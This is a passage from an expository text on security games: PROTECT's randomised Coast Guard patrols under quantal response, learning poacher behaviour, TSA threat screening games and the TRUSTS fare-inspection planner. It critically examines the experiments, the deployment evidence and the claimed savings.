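There are far too many possible patrols to list, so PROTECT merges those that visit the same areas with the same activities and differ only in order. It also drops any patrol if another protects every area at least as well and at least one area better. After computing a probability for each remaining patrol, it picks the order of visits and the starting hour at random.

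One officer noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test and asked whether the program had a fault. The program was working correctly. Each of the 24 hours has about an 8 per cent chance of never coming up in 60 draws, so about two should be missing.

### Quantal response

The model of imperfect choice in PROTECT is quantal response, which McKelvey and Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995. Let U₁, U₂ and so on be the attacker's expected payoffs from the targets under the defender's plan. The probability of an attack on target i is then

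qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / (exp(λU₁) + exp(λU₂) + … + exp(λUₙ))

The rationality parameter, λ, is zero or more. At zero, the attacker picks a target at random. As λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always picking the target with the highest payoff. For any two targets, the ratio of the attack probabilities is exp(λ × the difference in payoff), so the attacker makes large mistakes less often than small ones.

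In the two-target game from the first section, the attacker's expected payoff is 5 − 8c from target 1 and 2c − 1 from target 2, where c is the coverage of target 1. At c = 0.5, these payoffs are 1 and 0. The second column of the table shows how often each attacker chooses target 1 at this coverage. The last two columns show the defender's best plan against each attacker and her payoff from it.

| λ | Attacks on target 1 when c = 0.5 | Best c | Defender's payoff at best c |
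|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.596 | 0.35 |
| Perfect choice | 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Against a random attacker, the defender should always guard the more valuable target, because her choice doesn't affect which target is attacked. As λ rises, her best probability of guarding that target approaches 0.6, as in the basic model.

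But her payoff is lowest at λ = 6 and rises again as the attacker chooses more accurately. At c = 0.6, the two targets are equally attractive to him. Her payoff of 0.4 in the basic model depends on him choosing target 1, whereas a quantal attacker chooses each target half the time, which gives her 0.3. At λ = 6, he is too careless to respond to the small reduction in c that would sway a perfect attacker, and a large reduction would lose her more than it gained. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, found the same dip in a game about defending a computer network and concluded that moderately confused attackers do the most damage.

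The meaning of a λ value depends on the scale of the payoffs. If every payoff were ten times as large, λ = 0.15 would describe the same behaviour as λ = 1.5 does here.

### Why the calculation gets harder

Every target now has some chance of attack, so the defender can no longer plan for an attack on one target at a time, as she could in the basic model. Her payoff is an average over all the targets, with exponential weights that change as she moves the guards.

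This makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, a plan halfway between two others earns the defender at least the average of their payoffs, but here it can earn less. Against an attacker with λ = 1.5, covering target 1 with probability 0.7 earns the defender 0.16, and covering it all the time earns −0.99. The average is −0.42, but covering it with probability 0.85, halfway between the two, earns −0.48.

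A program that improves a plan step by step may stop at a plan that no small change can improve, even though a very different plan would be better. This can't happen in the two-target game, where the payoff has a single peak, but larger games can have several. Rahman and colleagues ran 50 searches from random starting points on each of their games. Nearly all reached the same best plan, but a few stopped at a slightly worse peak.

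PROTECT uses an algorithm called PASAQ, which guesses a payoff r and checks whether any plan can achieve it. The defender's expected payoff is a fraction, N/D, where D is the sum of exponentials from the formula above. N/D is at least r exactly when N − rD is at least zero, and N − rD is a sum of terms that each depend on the coverage of only one target. PASAQ approximates the curve of each term with short line segments, which turns the check into a mixed-integer linear program of the kind that DOBSS solves. If some plan achieves r, the algorithm raises its guess, and otherwise it lowers it. An and colleagues proved that, with enough line segments and guesses, the result can come as close to the best plan as the user likes.

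### Experiments with human players

The case for quantal response came from laboratory games. In the experiment An and colleagues report, each player chose one of eight gates to attack while three guards protected the gates. The player saw the payoffs at every gate and the exact probability that a guard was there. Each player started with $8 and won or lost 10 cents per point, and the average player took home about $14.

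The researchers used seven sets of payoffs and tested five defence plans on each, with 40 people in the attacker's role:

- a plan for quantal attackers;
- the DOBSS plan, for perfect attackers;
- a plan from an algorithm called COBRA, which allows for small mistakes and for biases in how people judge probabilities they have had little chance to observe;
- a plan based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh risky gains and losses;
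- a version of the prospect theory plan that also allows for random error.

The quantal plan gave the defender a higher average payoff than DOBSS for all seven sets of payoffs, and the difference was statistically significant for five. It also beat COBRA on all seven, significantly on three. The plain prospect theory plan did worse than the quantal plan every time and, to the researchers' surprise, worse than COBRA too. Adding random error improved it a great deal, so that it matched the quantal plan on four sets of payoffs and lost on three. Allowing for error seems to have mattered more than the choice of psychological theory.

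These players knew the guards' probabilities exactly, whereas a terrorist watching a harbour has to estimate them, which should add mistakes. But they were also playing for small sums, and someone who has planned an attack for months may choose more carefully. The experiment is good evidence that people don't maximise perfectly, even in a simple game with all the information in front of them, but it is much weaker evidence of how far a real attacker would fall short.

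### Setting λ for Boston

PROTECT needed a value of λ for attackers whom nobody had observed. With the Boston payoffs, an attacker at λ = 0.5 behaved almost randomly, and one at λ = 4 concentrated on a single target. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour advised using a broad range, so the designers treated any value from 0.5 to 4 as possible. They computed a plan for each of several values and tested each plan against attackers whose λ was drawn uniformly from that range. The plan for λ = 1.5 did best on average.

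A firm of risk analysts supplied the payoffs, considering economic damage, injuries and deaths at each target. For simplicity, the designers made the game zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the plan for a perfect attacker also gives the defender the best possible guarantee, because no attack can leave her with less than the plan's stated payoff. PROTECT's quantal plan gives up some of that guarantee to do better against attackers who make mistakes.

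In simulations, the trade was worthwhile throughout the range from 0.5 to 4. The PROTECT plan was also less sensitive to disruption. When the researchers shifted each target's coverage by up to 0.1 or 0.2, as might happen if a crew had to leave for other duties, PROTECT outperformed DOBSS at every value of λ they tried. The DOBSS plan leaves several targets equally bad for the defender, so an error is likely to reduce coverage at one of them, whereas the PROTECT plan usually has only one such target.

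### What changed in Boston

An and colleagues published charts of real patrols before and after PROTECT was introduced, with the counts blurred for security. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on the fifth day of the week and nearly stopped on the second, a pattern an attacker could exploit. The more valuable areas got more visits than the others on only some days. Afterwards, the weekly dip disappeared and the valuable areas consistently got more visits. The U.S. Coast Guard also reports that the old patterns disappeared and that high-value sites received more patrols. The designers had redrawn the areas between the two charts, but the charts still show that crews patrolled less predictably. They don't show whether this deterred anyone.

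To evaluate deterrence, the Coast Guard used its Adversarial Perspective Team, which studies ports as an attacker with ties to al-Qaeda might. The team assessed Boston before and after the change and found what An and colleagues call a "positive trend" in deterrence, though they give no figures. The team was not independent, because its advice had helped persuade the designers to stop assuming a perfectly rational attacker, and it had taught boat crews how to conduct the patrols. That training may also account for part of any improvement in deterrence.

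Crews had documented no illicit activity in the port before PROTECT and reported some afterwards, with no increase in boats or staff. Port businesses said the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere. An and colleagues take the reports as support for the program, but they attribute the better patrols to both PROTECT and the team's guidance. The project had also led the Coast Guard to rewrite its patrol tactics. Rear Admiral Daniel Neptun, whose district included Boston, spoke in Defense Media Network of "invigorated boatcrews", which suggests another reason crews might have noticed more. The Coast Guard judged the trial a success and extended PROTECT to New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

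### The hundred million dollars

People often claim that these systems have saved the US government over $100 million. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026), for example, makes this claim about the systems at Los Angeles airport, the air marshal service and the Coast Guard combined. It cites two articles from 2020, both of which estimate net present value, the value of a project's benefits over the years minus its costs. Those benefits need not be money saved.

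*Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2020), by von Winterfeldt, Farrow and co-workers, covers ten research products for the Coast Guard, including tools for detecting explosives and forecasting hurricanes. Most of what these products do is unrelated to game theory. The median estimate of their combined net present value is about $385 million, with a range from $54 million at the 5th percentile to $877 million at the 95th.

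In the other article, *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020), Farrow and von Winterfeldt find large net benefits for both airport patrols and air marshals, though they acknowledge large uncertainties about how much the programs reduced risk. Their method can value a relative improvement in security without a measure of how secure the airport or the flights were to begin with, but only by assuming rationality.

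Separate figures for the three programs appear in a later summary of 25 such analyses, by von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*:

| Program | Cost | Median net present value | Benefits per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS (air marshals) | $1.75 million | $529.8 million | $304 |
| PROTECT (ports) | $0.71 million | $35.5 million | $51 |
| ARMOR (Los Angeles airport) | $1.06 million | $29.0 million | $28 |

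The median estimates total roughly $594 million, although medians do not strictly add up, so "over $100 million" is if anything a modest summary. IRIS accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total, and the other two programs for only about $64 million combined. "Saved" is also the wrong word for much of it. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues list ARMOR as an example of cost savings but PROTECT as an example of reduced vulnerability, so PROTECT's $35.5 million is a modelled value of lower risk, not a budget saving.

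Such a value is very hard to check. By the same summary, the attacks of September 2001 cost the US economy about $150 billion. A patrol schedule that lowered the chance of an attack on that scale by one in 4,000 would be worth about $37 million, but no one could detect so small a change from records of patrols or arrests. The analysts who made the estimates worked at CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California that had supported the work on PROTECT. They found that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 cases, and peer reviewers judged their analyses favourably.

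### Learning from poachers

Port security has almost no past attacks to learn from, whereas wildlife rangers face far too many. An and Tambe class the protection of animals, fish and forests as "green security games", which differ from the airport and port games in several ways. Many poachers are active at once and each returns repeatedly, so the game continues after an attack. A failed attempt has milder consequences for a poacher than for a terrorist, so he plans less and watches the patrols less closely. He still plans more than a pure opportunist would, because going deep into a forest is dangerous. The animals also move, and the area to protect may be vast.

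Rangers can therefore work in rounds. They follow one random plan for a month or so, collect reports of illegal activity, revise their model of the poachers and draw up a new plan. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), a program of this kind, learns a model of poachers' behaviour from poaching records. By the time An and Tambe wrote, researchers had tested decision aids for wildlife protection at sites in several countries. Because attacks are frequent, rangers can also test the model's predictions in a way that isn't possible in Boston, by searching places it rates as likely and unlikely targets and comparing what they find.

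With quantal response, learning can be as simple as finding the λ that makes the recorded attacks most probable. Suppose two areas of a park have the payoffs of the two-target game and rangers cover each half the time, so area 1 is worth 1 more to a poacher than area 2. If 73 of 100 snares are in area 1, the ratio is 2.7 to 1, which is close to exp(1), so λ is about 1.

However, rangers find snares only where they look. Suppose they cover area 1 with probability 0.7 and area 2 with probability 0.3. Area 2 is then worth 1 more to a poacher than area 1, so if λ is 1, about 269 of every 1,000 snares will be in area 1 and 731 in area 2. The rangers will find 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, or about 188 and 219. They would estimate λ at 0.15 from these counts and conclude that the poachers choose almost at random, when in fact the poachers are avoiding the patrols.

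The error can reinforce itself. The best plan against random poachers is to concentrate patrols on the most valuable area, which leaves the other area with even fewer patrols and recorded snares. Dividing each count by the chance of detection would correct the estimate, but rangers seldom know that chance because they can walk past a hidden snare. No correction works for an area they never visit, so some patrols have to go to places that look unpromising to find out what is there.

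### When the model of the attacker is wrong

In Boston, hired analysts judged the payoffs, and λ was a compromise within a range that experts had suggested. Records of attacks can improve these estimates for poachers, subject to the bias just described. A terrorist's preferences remain a guess, so a plan that is optimal against the assumed attacker may work poorly against the real one.

One response is to avoid modelling the attacker's behaviour, as James Pita and co-workers did in 2012 with a method called MATCH. Rahman and colleagues describe it as using robust optimisation to protect the defender when the attacker departs from the best choice, without predicting which departures are likely. MATCH can do better than quantal response when the defender has misjudged λ.

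Rahman and colleagues defend quantal response as a kind of insurance that is worth having even if attackers do not follow the formula. In their game, a defender hides a decoy on a network of 8 or 16 devices with real, published security flaws, and an attacker chooses which device to attack. The researchers computed plans for six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and tested each against attackers with each of the six values, in four versions of the game. The quantal plan beat the strong Stackelberg plan in all 144 combinations.

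The margins were often tiny. In the main version, the defender's payoff was around −77, and the quantal plan improved it by between 0.03 and 0.49, or less than 1 per cent. The abstract reports gains of 46 to 175 per cent from a separate set of runs with 25 different settings. Those gains are hard to reconcile with these margins.

The explanation for the advantage is more persuasive than the percentages. The two plans put decoys in nearly the same places, but the Stackelberg plan assumes that an attacker who is indifferent among several devices will choose the one best for the defender. A quantal attacker splits evenly among them, so the plan earns less than its nominal payoff. The shortfall is the difference between the best of the tied outcomes and their average. In the two-target game it is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and in the main network game it was about half a point. In a version that used an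 older scoring system for the flaws, nine devices were tied, and a plan with a nominal payoff of −63 earned about −80. Such ties are common in networks because they contain many identical machines.

In a harder test, the researchers kept a single plan, for λ = 2, and tried it against 18 attackers who do not follow the quantal formula at all. It did better than the Stackelberg plan against 12 of them, including some whose errors had a different statistical pattern and some who settled for any target that was good enough. It effectively tied against two and did worse against four, by 0.12 to 0.24 points. Those four mostly make one definite choice, such as one who picks the best target most of the time and a random one otherwise. A plan that averaged over all six values of λ gained only about another tenth of a point, and only against the most rational attackers.

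In all these tests, the defender knew the attacker's payoffs, so the tests address the concern about behaviour much better than the concern about payoffs. An and colleagues did add payoff errors to their simulations of PROTECT, and concluded that it withstood them better than a plan designed for perfectly rational attackers. But the researchers chose the size of those errors, and nobody knows how far the analysts' payoff estimates for Boston were from a real attacker's payoffs.

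Payoffs can also be uncertain to the attacker. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies players who dislike risk and must act before they know the conditions. One of his measures values an uncertain payoff X at

−(1/θ) × ln(average of exp(−θX))

where a larger θ gives more weight to bad outcomes. Suppose that snares in area A bring a poacher 10 in a dry month and nothing in a wet one, while area B brings nothing in a dry month and 8 in a wet one, and that the two kinds of month are equally likely. Area A is better on average, by 5 to 4, so a poacher who is indifferent to risk would put every snare there. If θ is 0.5, that choice is worth only 1.4 to him. His best plan is to put 47 per cent of his snares in A and the rest in B, which is worth about 4.5.

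Sinha found this kind of spreading in experiments based on data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. Simulated attackers who were more averse to risk divided their attacks among more targets, which changed the defender's best patrols. The defender could do better by planning for the players' attitudes to risk than by ignoring them. However, Sinha proved that finding even an approximately optimal plan is NP-hard.

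Spread-out attacks therefore have at least two possible explanations, which call for different patrols. Fitting a quantal model to the poacher in the example would give λ = 0, because he sets slightly more snares in the area that is worse on average. Rangers who relied on this model would expect him to ignore their patrols, but he has chosen carefully and would move his snares if they covered one area more heavily.

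## Screening airline passengers

Officers at an airport checkpoint inspect everyone, whereas patrols leave most targets unguarded most of the time. The checkpoint officers must decide how thoroughly to inspect each person. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) modelled this problem as a "threat screening game" for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints at US airports and was then screening about 800 million passengers a year.

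The attacker in this game hides among ordinary passengers, who take up time on the same machines. An inspection can also fail. A metal detector, for example, will not find plastic explosives. Better machines are often slower, so officers cannot use them on everyone. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) also notes that, whereas one guard on patrol may protect several targets, it can take several devices to screen one passenger.

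### The threat screening game

The defender divides the day into time windows and sorts passengers into categories by risk level and flight. The attacker chooses a window, a flight and an attack method, such as carrying non-metallic explosives on his body. He cannot choose his risk level, which the TSA assigns from information such as his flight history. The defender does not know the attacker's risk level but knows how likely each level is, as with the attacker types at Los Angeles airport.

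Officers send each passenger through a "team" of one or more devices. Each team has a known probability of detecting each attack method. McCarthy, Vayanos and Tambe (2017), in *Staying Ahead of the Game*, show how to calculate this probability when the devices' errors are independent. The team misses an attack only if every device misses it, so a scanner that detects 90 per cent of attacks and a metal detector that detects 30 per cent would together detect 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 93 per cent. Independence is an optimistic assumption for devices that look for the same thing, since two metal detectors would both miss a ceramic knife.

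Suppose that a category has N passengers in some window, and that the plan sends n₁ of them to team 1, n₂ to team 2 and so on. If the teams detect a certain attack method with probabilities E₁, E₂ and so on, the chance of detecting that attack in this category is

x = (E₁n₁ + E₂n₂ + …) / N

This detection probability replaces the coverage probability in the basic model's payoffs. The defender's plan must assign every passenger to a team, and the number of passengers assigned to teams that use a given device cannot exceed that device's capacity in any time window.

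Brown and colleagues make the game zero-sum, so the attacker's best choice is always the worst one for the defender. She can therefore solve a single linear program instead of one for each choice he might make. The program maximises the average of s over the risk levels, weighted by their probabilities, where s is her payoff against an attacker of a given level. For each level, s can be no higher than her expected payoff from any window, flight and method that the attacker could choose.

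### An example with two devices

Suppose 60 high-risk and 120 low-risk passengers arrive for a flight in one hour, where "high-risk" means only that the TSA knows little about them. A scanner detects 90 per cent of attacks but can screen only 60 people an hour. A metal detector detects 30 per cent and can screen everyone. Each passenger goes through one or the other. The defender loses 100 if an attack goes undetected and nothing if it is detected.

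For simplicity, the example has one type of attacker, who can try to enter either group. Joining the low-risk group requires a background check, which stops half of the attackers who try. An attempted attack through that group therefore does half as much damage on average.

| Plan | High-risk passengers scanned | Low-risk passengers scanned | Expected loss, attack through high-risk group | Expected loss, attack through low-risk group |
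|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for everyone | 20 of 60 | 40 of 120 | 50 | 25 |
| Every high-risk passenger | 60 of 60 | none | 10 | 35 |
| Best plan | 40 of 60 | 20 of 120 | 30 | 30 |

The attacker chooses the group with the larger loss, so the defender loses 50, 35 and 30 under the three plans. Uniform screening uses too much of the scanner's time on a group that the background check already protects. Scanning every high-risk passenger leaves only the metal detector for the low-risk group, so the attacker chooses that group.

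To find the best plan, let h and l be the proportions of high-risk and low-risk passengers who go through the scanner. The loss is 100(0.7 − 0.6h) = 70 − 60h for the high-risk group and 50(0.7 − 0.6l) = 35 − 30l for the low-risk group. Using the scanner fully means 60h + 120l = 60. With that constraint, the two losses are equal when h = 2/3 and l = 1/6.

The best way to choose whom to scan depends on how many attackers the background check stops. If it stopped none, it would be best to give every passenger the same chance of being scanned. If it stopped at least six in seven, the officers should scan all the high-risk passengers and nobody else.

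It also depends on how well the devices work. At a U.S. House hearing in 2015, a speaker cited leaked findings from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general that TSA screening had failed to detect explosives 96 per cent of the time. If both devices in the example performed that poorly, an attack through the high-risk group would cause a loss of 96 under any of the three plans.

### From averages to real passengers

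The best plan in the example happens to use whole numbers. A linear program will often return fractions, such as 2.8 passengers for a team, and as with the air marshals, it may be impossible to turn these into a random draw of real assignments. Suppose there are three devices, each of which can take one passenger an hour, and three teams, each using a different pair of devices. Any two teams share a device, so only one team can work at a time. A linear program could still run each team with probability 1/2, for a total of 1.5 passengers an hour, because this keeps each device within its limit on average.

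Brown and colleagues proved that finding the best plan officers can carry out is NP-hard. Listing every possible assignment is infeasible because recent screening games have more than 10^33 of them, according to Sinha and colleagues. Brown and colleagues developed the Marginal Guided Algorithm, which starts from the linear program's solution and divides the capacity of shared devices into fixed quotas.

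In the paper's example, devices A and B can each take six passengers. The ideal plan sends 3 passengers through A alone, 2.8 through both and 3.2 through B alone. Splitting B's places into whole-number quotas for the two groups that use it would rule this plan out, because 2.8 and 3.2 passengers need quotas of at least 3 and 4, which exceed six in total. Splitting A's places into 3 and 3 preserves the plan and allows a suitable random draw. If no split preserves the ideal plan, the algorithm tries the whole numbers on either side of the fractional ones and looks for the best mixture of the resulting plans.

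### Computational experiments

Brown and colleagues tested the algorithm on random games with five risk levels, five kinds of device, ten teams, three attack methods and one time window. They drew the attacker's gain from an undetected attack at random between 1 and 10, and averaged each result over 30 games. They compared the algorithm with column generation, which adds one assignment at a time and which ASPEN uses for air marshals. Column generation often reached its limit of 1,000 rounds without finishing. The new algorithm was several orders of magnitude faster, and its plans matched the linear program's payoff, which no real plan can exceed.

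They also compared sorting passengers by risk level and flight, by risk level alone, and not at all. Sorting by both gave the defender the best payoff for every number of flights tested. In one game with five flights, the two coarser methods protected flight 5 adequately but left flight 3 vulnerable. Finer categories cannot lower the defender's payoff in this model, because the defender can treat two categories alike. The comparison could therefore show only the size of the gain, which depended on payoffs the researchers had drawn at random.

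The zero-sum assumption fails if, for example, a terrorist group values a flight for its symbolism more than the defender does. *Get Me to My GATE On Time* (Schlenker, Brown and colleagues, 2016) dropped the assumption and proved that the problem is then NP-hard even if fractions of passengers are allowed. Its algorithm, GATE, first considers each type of attacker alone and discards any choice that could never be that attacker's best. With four types and two choices each, there are 16 combinations to examine. If this step eliminates one choice for three of the types, only two combinations remain.

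GATE was still too slow on large games until the researchers added shortcuts, such as stopping after 30 successive combinations brought no improvement. A standard solver took almost 10,000 seconds with 80 flights. The versions with the stopping rule were about ten times faster on average, and the best of them was 20 times faster with 120 flights. These versions lowered the defender's payoff, which averaged about −0.6 with 60 flights, by at most 0.041. The best version solved games with 200 flights in 40 minutes. These games also used invented data because real data were unavailable.

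### Delay and detection

In the original game, the defender knows how many passengers will arrive in each time window, and officers screen all of them before the window ends. In practice, passengers arrive in bursts before departures. McCarthy and colleagues assumed that the airport knows who is flying but not when they will reach the checkpoint. In their simulations, a plan based on average arrivals failed 98 per cent of the time. Their plan adjusts to the number of people who have already arrived and lets some wait until the next window, with a penalty for each person delayed. It improved the defender's average payoff by more than 50 per cent over the old plan with emergency repairs.

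Capacity can also fall when officers miss work. The House Homeland Security Committee's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026) describes lines of more than three and four hours during that year's 76-day shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, when unusually many officers were absent. If absences in the example reduce the scanner's capacity from 60 people an hour to 40, the officers can keep the line moving by scanning only 36 high-risk and 4 low-risk passengers an hour, which raises the expected loss from 30 to 34. Or they can keep sending 60 people an hour to the scanner, which keeps the loss at 30, but after three hours 60 people are in line and a new arrival waits an hour and a half.

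In *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2019) minimise passenger delay while keeping risk below a maximum set by the agency. The agency therefore doesn't have to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a given risk of an attack, as it would if it minimised a weighted sum of the two. With a limit of 30 in the example, officers would have to scan each high-risk passenger with probability at least 2/3 and each low-risk passenger with probability at least 1/6. They could scan more people when the scanner was idle. The line would grow at busy hours, but an attacker who waited for one could not push the risk above the limit.

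Shah and colleagues' program chooses a team for each passenger on arrival, using the current length of each line, and learns by trial and error from simulated arrivals. It reduced the average delay by 25 per cent compared with earlier versions of the game, at the same level of risk. Shah and colleagues criticise the method of McCarthy and colleagues as too slow for a real airport, since it had produced solutions for at most 15 flights over a full day.

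### What the TSA adopted

The TSA began to move away from uniform screening before anyone proposed the threat screening game. Risk profiles for passengers date back to the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*, but the TSA at first treated passengers much alike. In October 2011 it introduced what became PreCheck, which lets travellers it considers low-risk keep their shoes and belts on and leave laptops in their bags. The share of passengers receiving expedited screening rose from under 3.5 per cent in 2011 to 44.3 per cent in 2014 (TSA, 2015). INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, credits mathematical work on risk-based screening with helping to shape PreCheck, but that work predates the game.

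The game was part of a more ambitious plan, the Dynamic Aviation Risk Management Solution (DARMS). The TSA wanted to estimate the total risk of each flight from eight kinds of information, including its passengers, cargo and airports. If the total exceeded a set limit, the agency might assign air marshals or rebook high-risk passengers. As a proof of concept, the CREATE centre at the University of Southern California used the threat screening game to compare the existing approach, screening passengers by risk level, with screening them by both risk level and flight. According to the TSA's presentation of the results, the two approaches did equally well when all flights were identical, but the existing one did worse than the other as flights became more varied.

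This was a comparison of models, and later accounts do not describe a trial with passengers at a checkpoint. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the game was "currently being evaluated" under DARMS, although they included it in a section on deployed applications. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports tests with real airport data, which can make a simulation more realistic but cannot show how officers or attackers would respond. The TSA worked with the same research group on a different game, GUARDS, which Pita, Tambe and colleagues describe as a way to divide the agency's resources among hundreds of security activities.

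The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) adopted screening by passenger risk. In testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2023), it described machines that check a traveller's identity document and retrieve the screening status that its Secure Flight system has assigned.

### Gaming the risk categories

Risk categories are most useful if attackers cannot choose which one they fall into. Suppose that the attacker in the example cannot switch groups, is equally likely to be in either, and causes a loss of 100 if undetected. Scanning every high-risk passenger then gives an expected loss of 10 if he is high-risk and 70 if he is low-risk. The average is 40, compared with 50 under uniform screening. Concentrating on the high-risk group reduces the expected loss whenever the chance that the attacker belongs to it is more than 1/3, its share of the passengers. But if attackers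 find a way into the low-risk group, the expected loss rises to 70, more than under uniform screening.

A terrorist group could probe the screening system by sending several members on ordinary trips without weapons, seeing which of them officers scan, and choosing a member who was not scanned to carry out the attack. If officers scanned all high-risk passengers and no others, one trip would reveal a member's risk category.

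Random screening slows attackers who take trial trips to learn their risk category. Under the best plan in the first example, a high-risk traveller avoids the scanner on one trip in three and a low-risk traveller on five in six, so a single trip without a scan reveals little. Three in a row would happen to only 4 per cent of high-risk travellers but 58 per cent of low-risk ones, so a patient group could still learn a good deal. The stronger protection is that even a low-risk traveller can never be sure of avoiding the scanner. In the game, the attacker knows his category and the plan, so this protection does not depend on keeping either secret.

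In a 2015 presentation, the TSA warned that "low-risk designation does not mean no-risk", and it listed the danger of people joining a low-risk group illegitimately among the things it assesses. The agency also says that it uses unpredictable measures throughout the airport and guarantees no one expedited screening. This is a form of randomisation, but it does not show that the TSA calculates the probabilities from a game.

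The selection has to be random. Kantor and Roberts (2025), in *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues*, found that many stadiums choose every nth visitor for an extra check. They explain how three people could defeat this. One goes through first and counts the interval between checks, and the other two swap places in line if necessary so that the one with the weapon is not chosen. An extra check on a random 30 per cent of visitors provides about 30 per cent of the benefit of checking everyone, while a predictable check on the same number provides very little. Some security directors still avoided random methods because they feared they could not justify the choice if an attacker got through.

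Categories also place unequal burdens on innocent people. The best plan in the first example scans high-risk passengers four times as often as low-risk ones, though nearly all high-risk passengers are harmless. Ways to qualify for the TSA's PreCheck have included frequent-flyer status and membership of a trusted-traveller programme, so someone who seldom flies may face heavier screening without having done anything suspicious. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023), a theoretical study of people who change their characteristics to pass a series of tests, raises the related concern that one of two initially similar groups may have more means to make the changes that the tests reward.

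Random selection by a computer deals with part of this problem, because officers cannot choose whom to pick within a category. Kantor and Roberts warn that extra checks chosen on the spur of the moment may reflect bias, or appear to. One security director told them that even choosing every nth person had led to unintentional profiling.

But a random draw within each category doesn't reduce the difference in scanning rates between categories. Reducing that difference would raise the expected loss. In the example, the loss would rise from 30 to 40 if officers scanned high-risk passengers only twice as often as low-risk ones, and to 50 if everyone had the same chance of being scanned.

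## Ticket inspection on the Los Angeles metro

Fare evasion is much more common than terrorist attacks on airports and ports, and far less harmful, since each evader costs the operator only the price of a ticket. In 2012 the Los Angeles metro carried about 300,000 riders a day and had no gates or turnstiles. The law required riders to buy a ticket before boarding, and uniformed officers from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department checked some riders' tickets on trains and in stations. Consultants had estimated in 2007 that 6 per cent of riders had no ticket and that evasion cost $5.6 million a year.

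The department planned its patrols by hand. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) describes a program to plan them instead, called Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems.

### When a rider buys a ticket

In the model, riders have already decided to travel and choose only whether to buy a ticket. Each makes the same trip at the same time every day, knows the chance of inspection on that trip, and wants to pay as little as possible. A 2002 survey gives some support to the assumption that riders travel regularly. It found that more than 82 per cent of them used the system at least three days a week.

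Let T be the ticket price, F the fine and c the probability of inspection on the rider's route. A ticket costs T, and evasion costs cF on average, so a rider buys a ticket when cF ≥ T, or c ≥ T/F. The fare was $1.50 and Yin and colleagues set the fine at $100, so the threshold is 1.5 per cent. Someone who commutes five days a week makes 200 trips in 20 weeks, so an average of three inspections in that time would make buying tickets worthwhile.

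Evaders could actually be fined $200, which would halve the threshold, but officers sometimes gave only a warning. Yin and colleagues note that a far larger fine would deter more people but would not be legal. TRUSTS therefore treats the fine as fixed and chooses only where the officers go.

### Many small violators

Riders pay either the fare or, on average, cF, whichever is less. With the figures above, that is the smaller of $1.50 and 100c dollars. The defender tries to maximise the total of these payments, because fares and fines both go to the government. This makes the game zero-sum, so it doesn't matter how riders break ties, since at exactly 1.5 per cent a rider pays $1.50 on average with or without a ticket.

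This game has the same mathematical form as the airport game with several types of attacker. Here, though, the types are groups of riders who all travel, and each group is weighted by its share of the ridership.

Maximising revenue is different from minimising evasion. Suppose 60,000 riders a day use a busy station, where officers can check 600 an hour. Another 4,000 use a quiet station, where officers can check all 200 who pass in an hour. The department has one hour of patrol a day, at a random time.

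| Plan | Coverage, busy station | Coverage, quiet station | Daily revenue | Evaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes at the busy station | 1% | 0 | $60,000 | 64,000 |
| 42 minutes at the busy station, 18 at the quiet one | 0.7% | 1.5% | $48,000 | 60,000 |

The first plan deters nobody but earns more, because officers check more people and collect more fines. If they had 90 minutes, they could raise coverage at the busy station to 1.5 per cent, and everyone there would buy a ticket. Further inspections there would earn nothing, so any extra time should go to the quiet station. People could die if an airport terminal were left unguarded, but leaving the quiet station unguarded costs at most $6,000 a day.

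### Patrols as paths through a timetable

TRUSTS represents a metro line as a network in which each point is a station at a particular time. From each point, officers can ride a train to the next station or wait there until the next train arrives or leaves. A patrol is a path through this network, and on each step officers check some share of the riders on that train or leaving that station. The program calculates the coverage of a rider's route by adding up these shares for the steps that overlap with the route, weighted by how often patrols take them. Adding is reasonable because officers who move through a train don't check the same people twice.

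There are trillions of possible patrols, too many to list, so TRUSTS uses a linear program to set the average number of patrols on each step, requiring that as many patrols leave each point as enter it. It then splits this flow into individual patrols and their probabilities, a task similar to turning the air marshals' coverage into assignments.

The simplest version of the program limited only the average length of a patrol. With a limit of one hour, officers could be scheduled to patrol for two hours on half the days and not at all on the others. Yin and colleagues fixed this by making a copy of the network for each starting time and cutting each copy off at the end of the shift.

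The program also has to limit how often officers change trains. A patrol from station A to B and back, and another from C to B and back, can cover the same steps as one from A through B to C and one from C through B to A, but the second pair requires no changes. The program therefore records how officers reached each point and applies a small penalty for each change. Without the penalty, the best four-hour patrols averaged 19 to 27 changes, depending on the line. Giving up 3 per cent of revenue reduced this to fewer than ten.

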